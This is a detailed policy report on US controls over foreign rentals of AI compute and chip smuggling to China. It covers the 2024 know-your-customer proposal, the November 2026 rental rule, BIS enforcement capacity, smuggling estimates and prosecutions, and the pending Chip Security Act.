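The identity checks began as a measure against cybercrime and espionage. In *Executive Order 13984*, Trump (2021) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. He signed it on January 19, the last full day of his first term. According to the order, foreign hackers rented American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moved to other servers before investigators could trace them. Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American cloud companies and sell it on, made the hackers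 even harder to trace.

The order gave the department 180 days to propose a rule, but it took three years. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) appeared on January 29, 2024. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also directed the department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and to make their foreign resellers check identities too.

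### Names, addresses and owners

Because of its origins, the proposal covered far more than AI. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software. This included free trials and services that store copies of websites close to their visitors. A Brazilian student trying a free server would have counted as a foreign customer, just as a foreign developer renting 10,000 GPUs would.

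Providers would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses from every customer, but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify any individual who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it. An American company would have needed verification if any of these individuals was foreign, so a Chinese investor could not have avoided it just by setting up a company in Delaware. Five Chinese investors who each owned 20 percent of the company might have avoided it, if none of them exercised substantial control.

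The Bureau of Industry and Security would have let providers choose how to verify customers, as long as the method gave them a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity. It decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Every year they would also have had to certify that their checks complied with the rule and tell the Commerce Department how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

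The rule would have reached foreign resellers through their contracts with American providers. A provider could have done business only with resellers that ran equivalent checks, and would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it found evidence that a reseller did not. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts from a particular foreign person, or from a whole country, after investigating a pattern of abuse. These "special measures" would have gone beyond gathering information, but the department could have used them only in response to hacking and similar activity, not to stop a Chinese company from training a chatbot.

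### Reports of foreign training runs

The AI part of the proposal was narrower. A provider would have had to report any foreign customer that rented its computers to train a large model whose abilities might help hackers, for example by finding software flaws. The report would have contained the customer's identifying details and disclosed that the training run existed. Biden's order required much more of American developers, who had to describe their security measures and safety tests.

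BIS left the technical threshold to later notices, saying only that the conditions might include the amount of compute used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own test, Executive Order 14110 required providers to report a foreign customer's training run only if it met both of the thresholds that applied separately to American companies. The run had to exceed 10^26 operations and use a cluster above the order's reporting threshold, which was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. If a foreign customer exceeded 10^26 operations by training a model for three months on 32,500 H100s, the provider would not have had to report the run, although an American developer would have had to report the same run.

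Providers normally can't read their customers' data, but they can calculate from a bill the most computation a customer could have used for training. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations, roughly a fortieth of the reporting threshold, however efficiently the software runs. A provider could have ruled out nearly all of its customers this way.

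The remaining customers would have been harder to sort. A company using 50,000 chips to train a model and one using the same number to run a popular chatbot would have similar bills. BIS asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. A customer could also have split its training between two providers, each of which would have seen only part of it.

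### The case for using cloud companies

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a similar measure aimed more directly at AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, they recommended that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. They borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who owns an account and report suspicious activity. They argued that controlling rentals could be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a seller has little control over a chip after delivery, while a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

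Heim and other colleagues developed the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which describes four jobs cloud companies could do: protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break rules. This approach is attractive in practice because a few large companies rent out much of the world's AI compute and, since they bill by the hour, already know roughly how much each customer uses.

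The researchers' scheme and the government's proposal differed mainly in how many customers they covered. Egan and Heim wanted no new checks for customers below a compute threshold, which would be adjusted over time. BIS proposed identity checks for every foreign customer and used a threshold only for the training reports. Checking every foreign customer makes sense against hackers, who may need only one cheap server, but it is an expensive way to find the few companies able to train a leading model.

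### Cost, privacy and lost business

Most of the objections come from comments on the 2021 notice. Commenters expected substantial costs and said that cloud companies usually asked new customers only for an email address and a payment method. BIS accepted that some companies would face extra costs and tried to reduce them by letting each company design its own checks and by offering exemptions to those with good security practices. A minimum size would probably have helped more, at least for the AI part of the rule.

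Some commenters thought the checks would fail because skilled hackers could get around them. This objection is serious for the order's original purpose, but less so for large AI training runs. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 10,000 H100s costs over $14 million a month, and a customer spending that much will normally have to negotiate a contract, so a stolen credit card would not be enough. A front company with a hidden owner might still succeed, and the ownership checks would catch it only if somebody investigated beyond the documents.

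Commenters worried about conflicts with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian privacy law. BIS replied briefly that the information was either unprotected or exempt. That reply seems too confident, because a German customer's home address is personal data under European law, and the European exemption for legal obligations covers obligations under EU or member state law, not American law. Providers could probably have found another legal basis for collecting most of the information, but BIS did not say which.

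Commenters also predicted that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies, particularly if they feared that the department might suddenly ban accounts from their country. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* notes that the proposal did not on its face apply to providers outside the United States. BIS also proposed not to count American companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers. A customer who needs 100,000 chips has fewer alternatives than one who needs to host a website, but the new data centers in Southeast Asia were one option. The proposal might therefore have given officials more information about foreign customers in general while giving the Chinese developers they most wanted to identify a reason to rent elsewhere.

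### From the proposal to the 2026 rule

BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final rule, so this report classifies the measure as proposed. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instructions to collect training reports and extend the checks to foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, so his second administration could still have finalized the identity checks.

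For the next two years BIS relied mostly on warnings about rentals. In a May 2025 policy statement, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat a data center that trained models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of weapons or military intelligence work. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist. But the statement did not require a license for ordinary commercial rentals. A year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's site in any country. This requirement again concerned chips that the company received itself.

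BIS required customer checks for one group of licenses. Its January 2026 policy on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, required Chinese buyers to screen their remote users and keep out unauthorized ones. A company in Beijing that bought H200s under a US license therefore had to check who was using them, while a data center in Malaysia that rented H100s to the same company had no clear duty to report the rental.

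### Twelve million TPP

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts rentals by controlling the chips that make them possible. Anyone who sends advanced chips or servers to a data center outside the United States needs a license if they know that it provides, or will provide, computing power with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries count as well. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is:

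12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The National Law Review also puts the limit at 758 H100s, which it equates to about 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300s would exceed it. Based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues, 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, but in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

At 40 percent utilization, a Chinese company that stayed just under the limit would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and a little over a year to complete one of 10^25, the European Union's reporting threshold. The rule therefore restricts renters well below the scale of frontier training. Unlike the 2024 reporting duty, it also applies whether customers use the chips to train models or to run finished ones. BIS justified this by saying that advanced models could support cyberattacks,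 espionage and weapons design.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together to stop customers from avoiding the limit by renting, for example, 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. According to Katten, these are sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data so that they work as a single unit, even if their only connection is digital. Ten unconnected sites would still fall outside the limit. They would be nearly useless for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, but each could run its own copy of a finished model.

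The rule is less clear when several Chinese customers use one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its introduction to computing power for "an entity", but WilmerHale's summary seems to combine the access of all covered companies. If WilmerHale is right, two unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 400 H100s each would put a data center over the limit.

BIS will decide license applications case by case and has not listed the factors it will consider. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to issuing licenses. That would make the rule milder than the ban on buying the same chips, under which Chinese companies mostly face a presumption of denial.

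The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese online shop, for example, can rent any number of chips to choose which shoes to show its customers, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the chips do nothing else. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. Since the same GPUs can run either kind of system, BIS will depend heavily on what the data center operator says its customer is doing.

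### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier has to find out who will use a data center before it can tell whether it needs a license. BIS expects the supplier to get information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to the National Law Review, if the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This makes it risky for a supplier not to ask, which it might prefer under ordinary export rules.

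The checks also extend beyond the companies that rent the chips to those companies' own clients. BIS language quoted by Holland & Knight covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data center operator in Japan may know that its customer is a software firm in Osaka, but not that the firm supplies a model to a manufacturer in Shenzhen.

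Suppose a Norwegian data center orders 2,000 H200s. It already rents 900 H100s to a company in Oslo whose parent is in Shanghai. The supplier has to ask about ownership, discover the parent and apply for a license. The control applies to chips destined for a data center that "is providing or will provide" more than the limit, so the supplier apparently needs the license even if all the new chips are for Norwegian hospitals.

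If the Oslo company had no Chinese parent when the H200s arrived, the supplier could have shipped them without a license. If a Shanghai company bought the Oslo firm a year later, the data center would need a license even though none of its chips had moved, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorization. Jones Day says suppliers must warn buyers about the license requirement when they deliver chips without a license.

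Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license to continue doing so. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no license by the deadline.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. It will consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with American officials. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls, so these countries' governments have a reason to check data centers themselves.

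A company based in the United States, or with an American parent, can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review, the reports must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to compile a fairly detailed list of American-owned chips in Malaysia, but they don't show what customers later do with the chips.

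This exemption does not cover the rental limit, which also applies to American data center operators. Microsoft could bring 10,000 H100s into Malaysia for its own cloud business without a license, but it would need one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company.

### Informing officials or informing suppliers

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule on rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to check | American cloud companies and their resellers | Chip suppliers and foreign data centers |
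| Whom they look for | All foreign customers | Companies tied to China, Macau or other embargoed countries |
| Threshold | None for identity checks; initially 10^26 operations for training reports | 12 million TPP |
| What BIS receives | Training reports and yearly certifications | License applications, and customer information on request |
| Effect on the customer | Can normally keep renting | Needs the supplier or data center to get a license |
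| Position in December 2026 | Proposed only | In force |

The 2024 proposal was mainly a visibility measure. A Chinese developer that gave its real name could have kept renting computing power, and officials would have learned about its largest training runs. The 2026 rule is a denial measure, although it also makes companies collect a lot of customer information. They use this information to decide whether a shipment needs a license, and most of it stays in their files unless BIS asks for it.

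Like the 2026 rule, the 2024 proposal would have left most customer records with the cloud companies. Officials would have received a customer's details only if the customer trained a very large model or investigators asked for them. But the proposal would have given the government a regular report on something it otherwise had no good way to see. Under the 2026 rule, BIS learns about a Chinese renter mainly when someone applies for permission to serve it, and a data center that turns away all Chinese customers has nothing to report about them.

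The two measures also cover different places. The National Law Review concludes that the 2026 rule does not by its terms cover renting chips in an American data center, because those chips have not left the country. Renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company therefore triggers a license requirement in Norway but not in Virginia, unless another restriction applies, such as the ban on supporting foreign military intelligence. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the Virginia data center check who the customer was.

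Officials may worry less about a data center in Virginia than one in Norway because they can much more easily inspect the Virginia center and order it to hand over records. They still need to know which records to ask for. Executive Order 13984 was meant to address that problem in 2021, at least for hackers, but the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have carried it out.

### Can BIS regulate rentals?

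BIS's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exporting items, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. Renting out a computer does not obviously fit any of these. BIS had advocated for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to people who use controlled technology over a network. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It has not become law, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

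WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS went ahead with the rule anyway, since its support for the bill suggested it thought it needed new powers. The firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and it has a good case for new shipments. A supplier that sends H100s to Norway is clearly exporting them, and American rules have long required licenses for ordinary goods because of what the buyer will do with them. The case is also reasonable when a data center takes on a Chinese customer later, because export regulations already count a change in an item's end use or end user within a country as a transfer.

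BIS's legal position is weakest for rentals that were already under way. If a data center bought its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, there is no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. BIS threatens operators who ignore the deadline with "future export restrictions". The threat may work even if the legal position is doubtful, because a data center that can't buy new American chips will soon lose customers.

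BIS's second argument is based on the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now says this phrase always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips in a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

The older 50 percent test and the new 12 million TPP limit cover different data centers. A data center that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company fails the 50 percent test but is below the TPP limit. One that rents 10,000 of its 100,000 H100s to the same company passes the 50 percent test but exceeds the TPP limit. The 50 percent test is harder to defend because BIS had told cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it did not clearly say that the 2023 wording was different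 until November 2026. A company that relied on that guidance could argue that it had no fair warning.

A court may not settle these questions soon. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company can't easily sue to overturn the rule. The dispute over BIS's authority might reach a judge only after BIS tries to penalize someone for renting out chips without a license.

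## Detecting and punishing violations

A company that sends H100s to Shenzhen without a license breaks American law, but it faces no penalty unless someone finds out. In the largest alleged smuggling cases, the chips went first to a buyer in Southeast Asia and then to China, so the first sale looked ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own investigators, but it relies heavily on sellers to notice suspicious buyers.

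### From a supplier's checks to a prosecution

Under the export regulations, a seller "knows" that a chip is going to a forbidden buyer if it is aware of a high probability of this and ignores it. On the day it dropped the diffusion framework in May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs for AI chip sales. They included a buyer who had never bought such chips before the October 2022 controls, a residential address, a refusal to say who would use the chips, and a lack of evidence that the data center had enough power and cooling. The guidance created no new duty, but a seller who ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance.

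Some sellers also inspect their customers' sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, mentions a broker's $120 million order large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted to China.

BIS itself makes two kinds of visits, called end-use checks. A pre-license check tests whether a buyer is genuine before BIS decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification tests whether the goods are where they should be. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), staff then rate the buyer as favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. Buyers rated unfavorable or unverified should go on an internal watch list, and an unfavorable rating should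 also lead to an investigation. Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia or Singapore needed no license, so BIS had no applications to review for them and had to pick out suspicious shipments from trade records and intelligence.

If BIS decides that a company is a risk, it can add the company to the Entity List without going to court, and suppliers then need a license to sell to it. In January 2025 BIS listed Sophgo, the Chinese designer whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, BIS added 465 parties in 2023, compared with 185 in 2013. A listing works well against an established company with a name to protect, but a smuggler can get around it by registering a new company.

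BIS can also bar someone from exporting or impose a civil penalty of up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Officers, budgets and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2024, of which $86 million went to enforcement. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) says the bureau had only 12 officers abroad, in ten cities including Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taipei, but none in Malaysia. Its field agents in the US averaged 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar cases typically have 6 to 10.

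BIS completed over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in 2024. GAO reports 1,509 for 2023 and 1,033 for 2013. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, or over 10,000 for each check in 2024.

Congress has since raised BIS's enforcement funding from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. He asked for $301 million and 65 officials in 2027. The request for the whole agency is $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

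The case for more staff is strong, but BIS has not shown how many it needs. GAO found that BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked for the model behind a newer staffing estimate, BIS did not supply it. More than half of the positions BIS gained between 2013 and 2024 went to an office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries, which is separate from export controls.

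The inspector general compared post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong with all American exports there:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Roughly one check per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |

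These ratios exaggerate the problem, because most exports are ordinary goods that need no license. If 5 percent of the 2024 exports needed one, the usual share for American exports, BIS checked about one in 500 of those. The jump in 2023 came after BIS warned in October 2022 that it would blacklist companies whose governments kept blocking checks.

BIS's handling of checks after ordering them is more worrying. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in the agency's records months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Because of delays in processing the other 76, staff failed to open investigations in five cases and left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the agency's software can't send reminders about overdue checks. The published audit blacks out the goods involved, so outsiders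 can't tell whether any were AI chips. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published a month earlier, also found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check for diversion to Russia and Belarus, recorded the results of those checks and followed up on them.

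AI chips should be easier to check than most goods because one data center can hold tens of thousands of them. A few dozen officers could plausibly visit every large site in Southeast Asia. But they must also confirm that the machines they are shown are the ones the buyer ordered, and in at least one inspection officers seem to have failed to do this.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

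The researchers estimated the number in two ways. For the first, they added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to cover undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered, partly because investigators find similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

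For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each was likely to handle, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result was 700,000. The final estimate averages the two, giving more weight to the first.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the first calculation. Epoch AI considers rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible, a range that changes the result eightfold. The list of allegations is also dominated by two cases, involving associates of the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which account for roughly 90 percent of the computing power on it. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be in a warehouse, the documented total would fall by more than a third.

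Other researchers have reached broadly similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. The agreement is less reassuring than it would be among independent estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed its assumptions about sellers.

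Trade records document far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The purchases in the Super Micro case alone were worth almost 190 times as much. Smugglers have good reason to keep restricted chips out of trade records, so the actual total may be much higher, but the larger estimates depend heavily on indictments, journalism and assumptions.

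Smuggling probably grew in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates are 169,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, and their total computing power tripled because the later chips were faster. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 may have contributed to the growth. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the following three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

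### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people connected with Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. BIS's enforcement budget for 2026 was about a twentieth of that $2.5 billion.

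Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that Liaw has not pleaded guilty and that Chang is a fugitive. Both are presumed innocent. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

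According to the indictment, Sun helped pass off nonworking servers to a Commerce Department inspector as the real ones, which had already gone to China. If so, BIS visited the right buyer and still missed the diversion. An inspector would evidently have to switch the machines on, or compare their electronic identities with the manufacturer's records, rather than just count them.

Megaspeed is a more doubtful case. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials and Singapore's police were investigating the company. Nvidia said its own inquiries had found no evidence of diversion. The gap of about 50,000 chips needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that any reached China, and Epoch AI's model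 allows for the possibility that none did.

The table shows the main cases from Kessler and from Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), along with chip cases that Epoch AI lists. David Peters runs enforcement at BIS.

| Case | Breach, alleged or settled | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | Exporting chip design software to companies on the Entity List | $95 million penalty | Civil penalty, 2025 |
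| Applied Materials | Exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List | $252 million penalty | Settlement, February 2026 |
| Bosch | Diversion of microelectronics and car software to a company on the Entity List | $36 million in penalties | Settlement |
| Super Micro associates | Conspiring to divert AI servers to China | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one case pending, one fugitive |
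| Hao Global, Texas | Smuggling H100s to China | 1,776 chips | Guilty plea |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Smuggling A100s to China | 400 chips | Charges in November 2025 |
| Three men in Singapore | Lying to server suppliers about the destination | $390 million of servers | Charges in February 2025 |

The three big corporate penalties concern machines, software and components rather than AI chips. Most of the chip defendants are small traders. TSMC, which made an estimated two million dies that ended up with Huawei, is in neither group. Reuters reported in April 2025 that it might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but Kessler did not mention one when he listed his agency's landmark cases fifteen months later.

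### Were the controls barely enforced?

Critics can support this claim with BIS's own evidence. For most of the period, a dozen officers abroad were responsible for monitoring worldwide trade in controlled American goods, and nobody at headquarters noticed that some of their checks never took place. The estimates suggest smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips. Kessler called the penalties before 2025 "anemic" and said his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

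He replies that enforcement changed under the Trump administration. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties were already double those of the previous year.

The increase is real, but measuring from 2024 makes it look larger than measuring from 2023 would. In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a maker of hard drives, which nearly equals the total for 2025. Penalties on one or two large companies can determine a year's total. Investigations also take years. Reuters reported in November 2023 that prosecutors were looking into Applied Materials, so Biden's officials deserve part of the credit for the 2026 settlement.

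Penalties are also a poor measure of how well a ban works, since they can rise when officials catch a larger share of violations or when there are more violations to catch. Smuggling and penalties both rose in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The chip prosecutions are better evidence that enforcement improved, because they target conduct that the chip bans made illegal. But they mostly punish people after the chips have gone, which doesn't stop Chinese data centers from using them.

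Whether the penalties deter anyone depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and resells them for 1.5 times the price, the lower of two markups that Epoch AI suggests. The gross profit is $50 million. The maximum civil penalty, calculated on the purchase price, is $200 million. If officials catch a quarter of such deals and impose the maximum each time, the average penalty is $50 million, equal to the profit. If the smuggler resells the chips for double the purchase price, the deal pays off on average. Prison is a further risk for anyone the United States can arrest, but a foreign front company may have no assets to seize, and its owners may never visit the country. Peters asked Congress to consider higher penalties.

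Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit covered its costs in fiscal 2025, when it cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, but the year before it brought in only about $30 million against a budget of $86 million. An agency that has to cover its costs with fines might also concentrate on rich American companies and neglect the small networks that smuggle chips.

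In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rewarding insiders suits smuggling cases well, because a large scheme needs warehouse staff, accountants and shippers who can see what's happening long before an officer visits. However, the extra reports would go to the same overloaded agents. The bill still needed the House's approval after the Senate vote.

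### Malaysia and Singapore

American officers can't search a Malaysian warehouse on their own authority, so enforcement there depends largely on the Malaysian government. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin, transship them or move them through its territory. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, so it addresses resale to China without limiting what Malaysian data centers can buy.

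A smuggler who deceives BIS can also hide the shipment from Malaysia's trade ministry, so the permit requirement will catch few determined offenders unless customs officers inspect cargo. But it makes an undeclared shipment a breach of Malaysian law, which Malaysian police can investigate without enforcing an American rule. If data centers have to disclose their imports and electricity use, as the trade minister announced in November 2026, officials could also compare those figures with the permits. A site that has imported 10,000 chips but draws enough power for only 2,000 would warrant an inspection.

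Singapore has relied mainly on its ordinary criminal law. Its government says it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but will not let companies use deception to get around them. In 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and officials said they did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

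Singapore's government said in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, although the company billed far more of its sales to Singapore. Many customers pay through a regional office and have their chips shipped elsewhere, so an investigator who started from invoices would look in the wrong country.

### Location verification

The Chip Security Act would give BIS evidence about where chips are after delivery. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges.

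The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a statement from the House committee on competition with China, says the bill requires location verification, a stronger requirement than the text contains. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that existing business practices can count as a mechanism. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion.

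A tracking system could check a chip's location by timing signals, as BIS had suggested for operators under the diffusion framework. A secure server in Johor, for example, could send a coded message that only a particular chip can answer. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometers away. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds, and a chip that answers in five can't be in China.

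The test can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing reply doesn't prove that it has moved, because congestion can delay a reply from the next building and a chip switched off for repairs won't answer at all. Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) quotes a former BIS agent named Dunlap, who expected many false alarms, each of which the agency would have to investigate. He preferred tracing paperwork and doing more end-use checks. The test would probably work better combined with these methods, since officers could use missing replies to decide which of several hundred sites to visit first.

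The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

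A weak version of the act could still pass without any tracking. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic site audits alone would satisfy the text. An owner who knows the date of an audit can arrange for the right machines to be there. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections, like those used for nuclear sites, and the Super Micro case supports this. Under the one-year deadline, chips could also leave the country without any mechanism until late 2027. Chips already abroad would need one only if they moved again.

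By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The agreed version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring and still leave the choice to the Commerce Department. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

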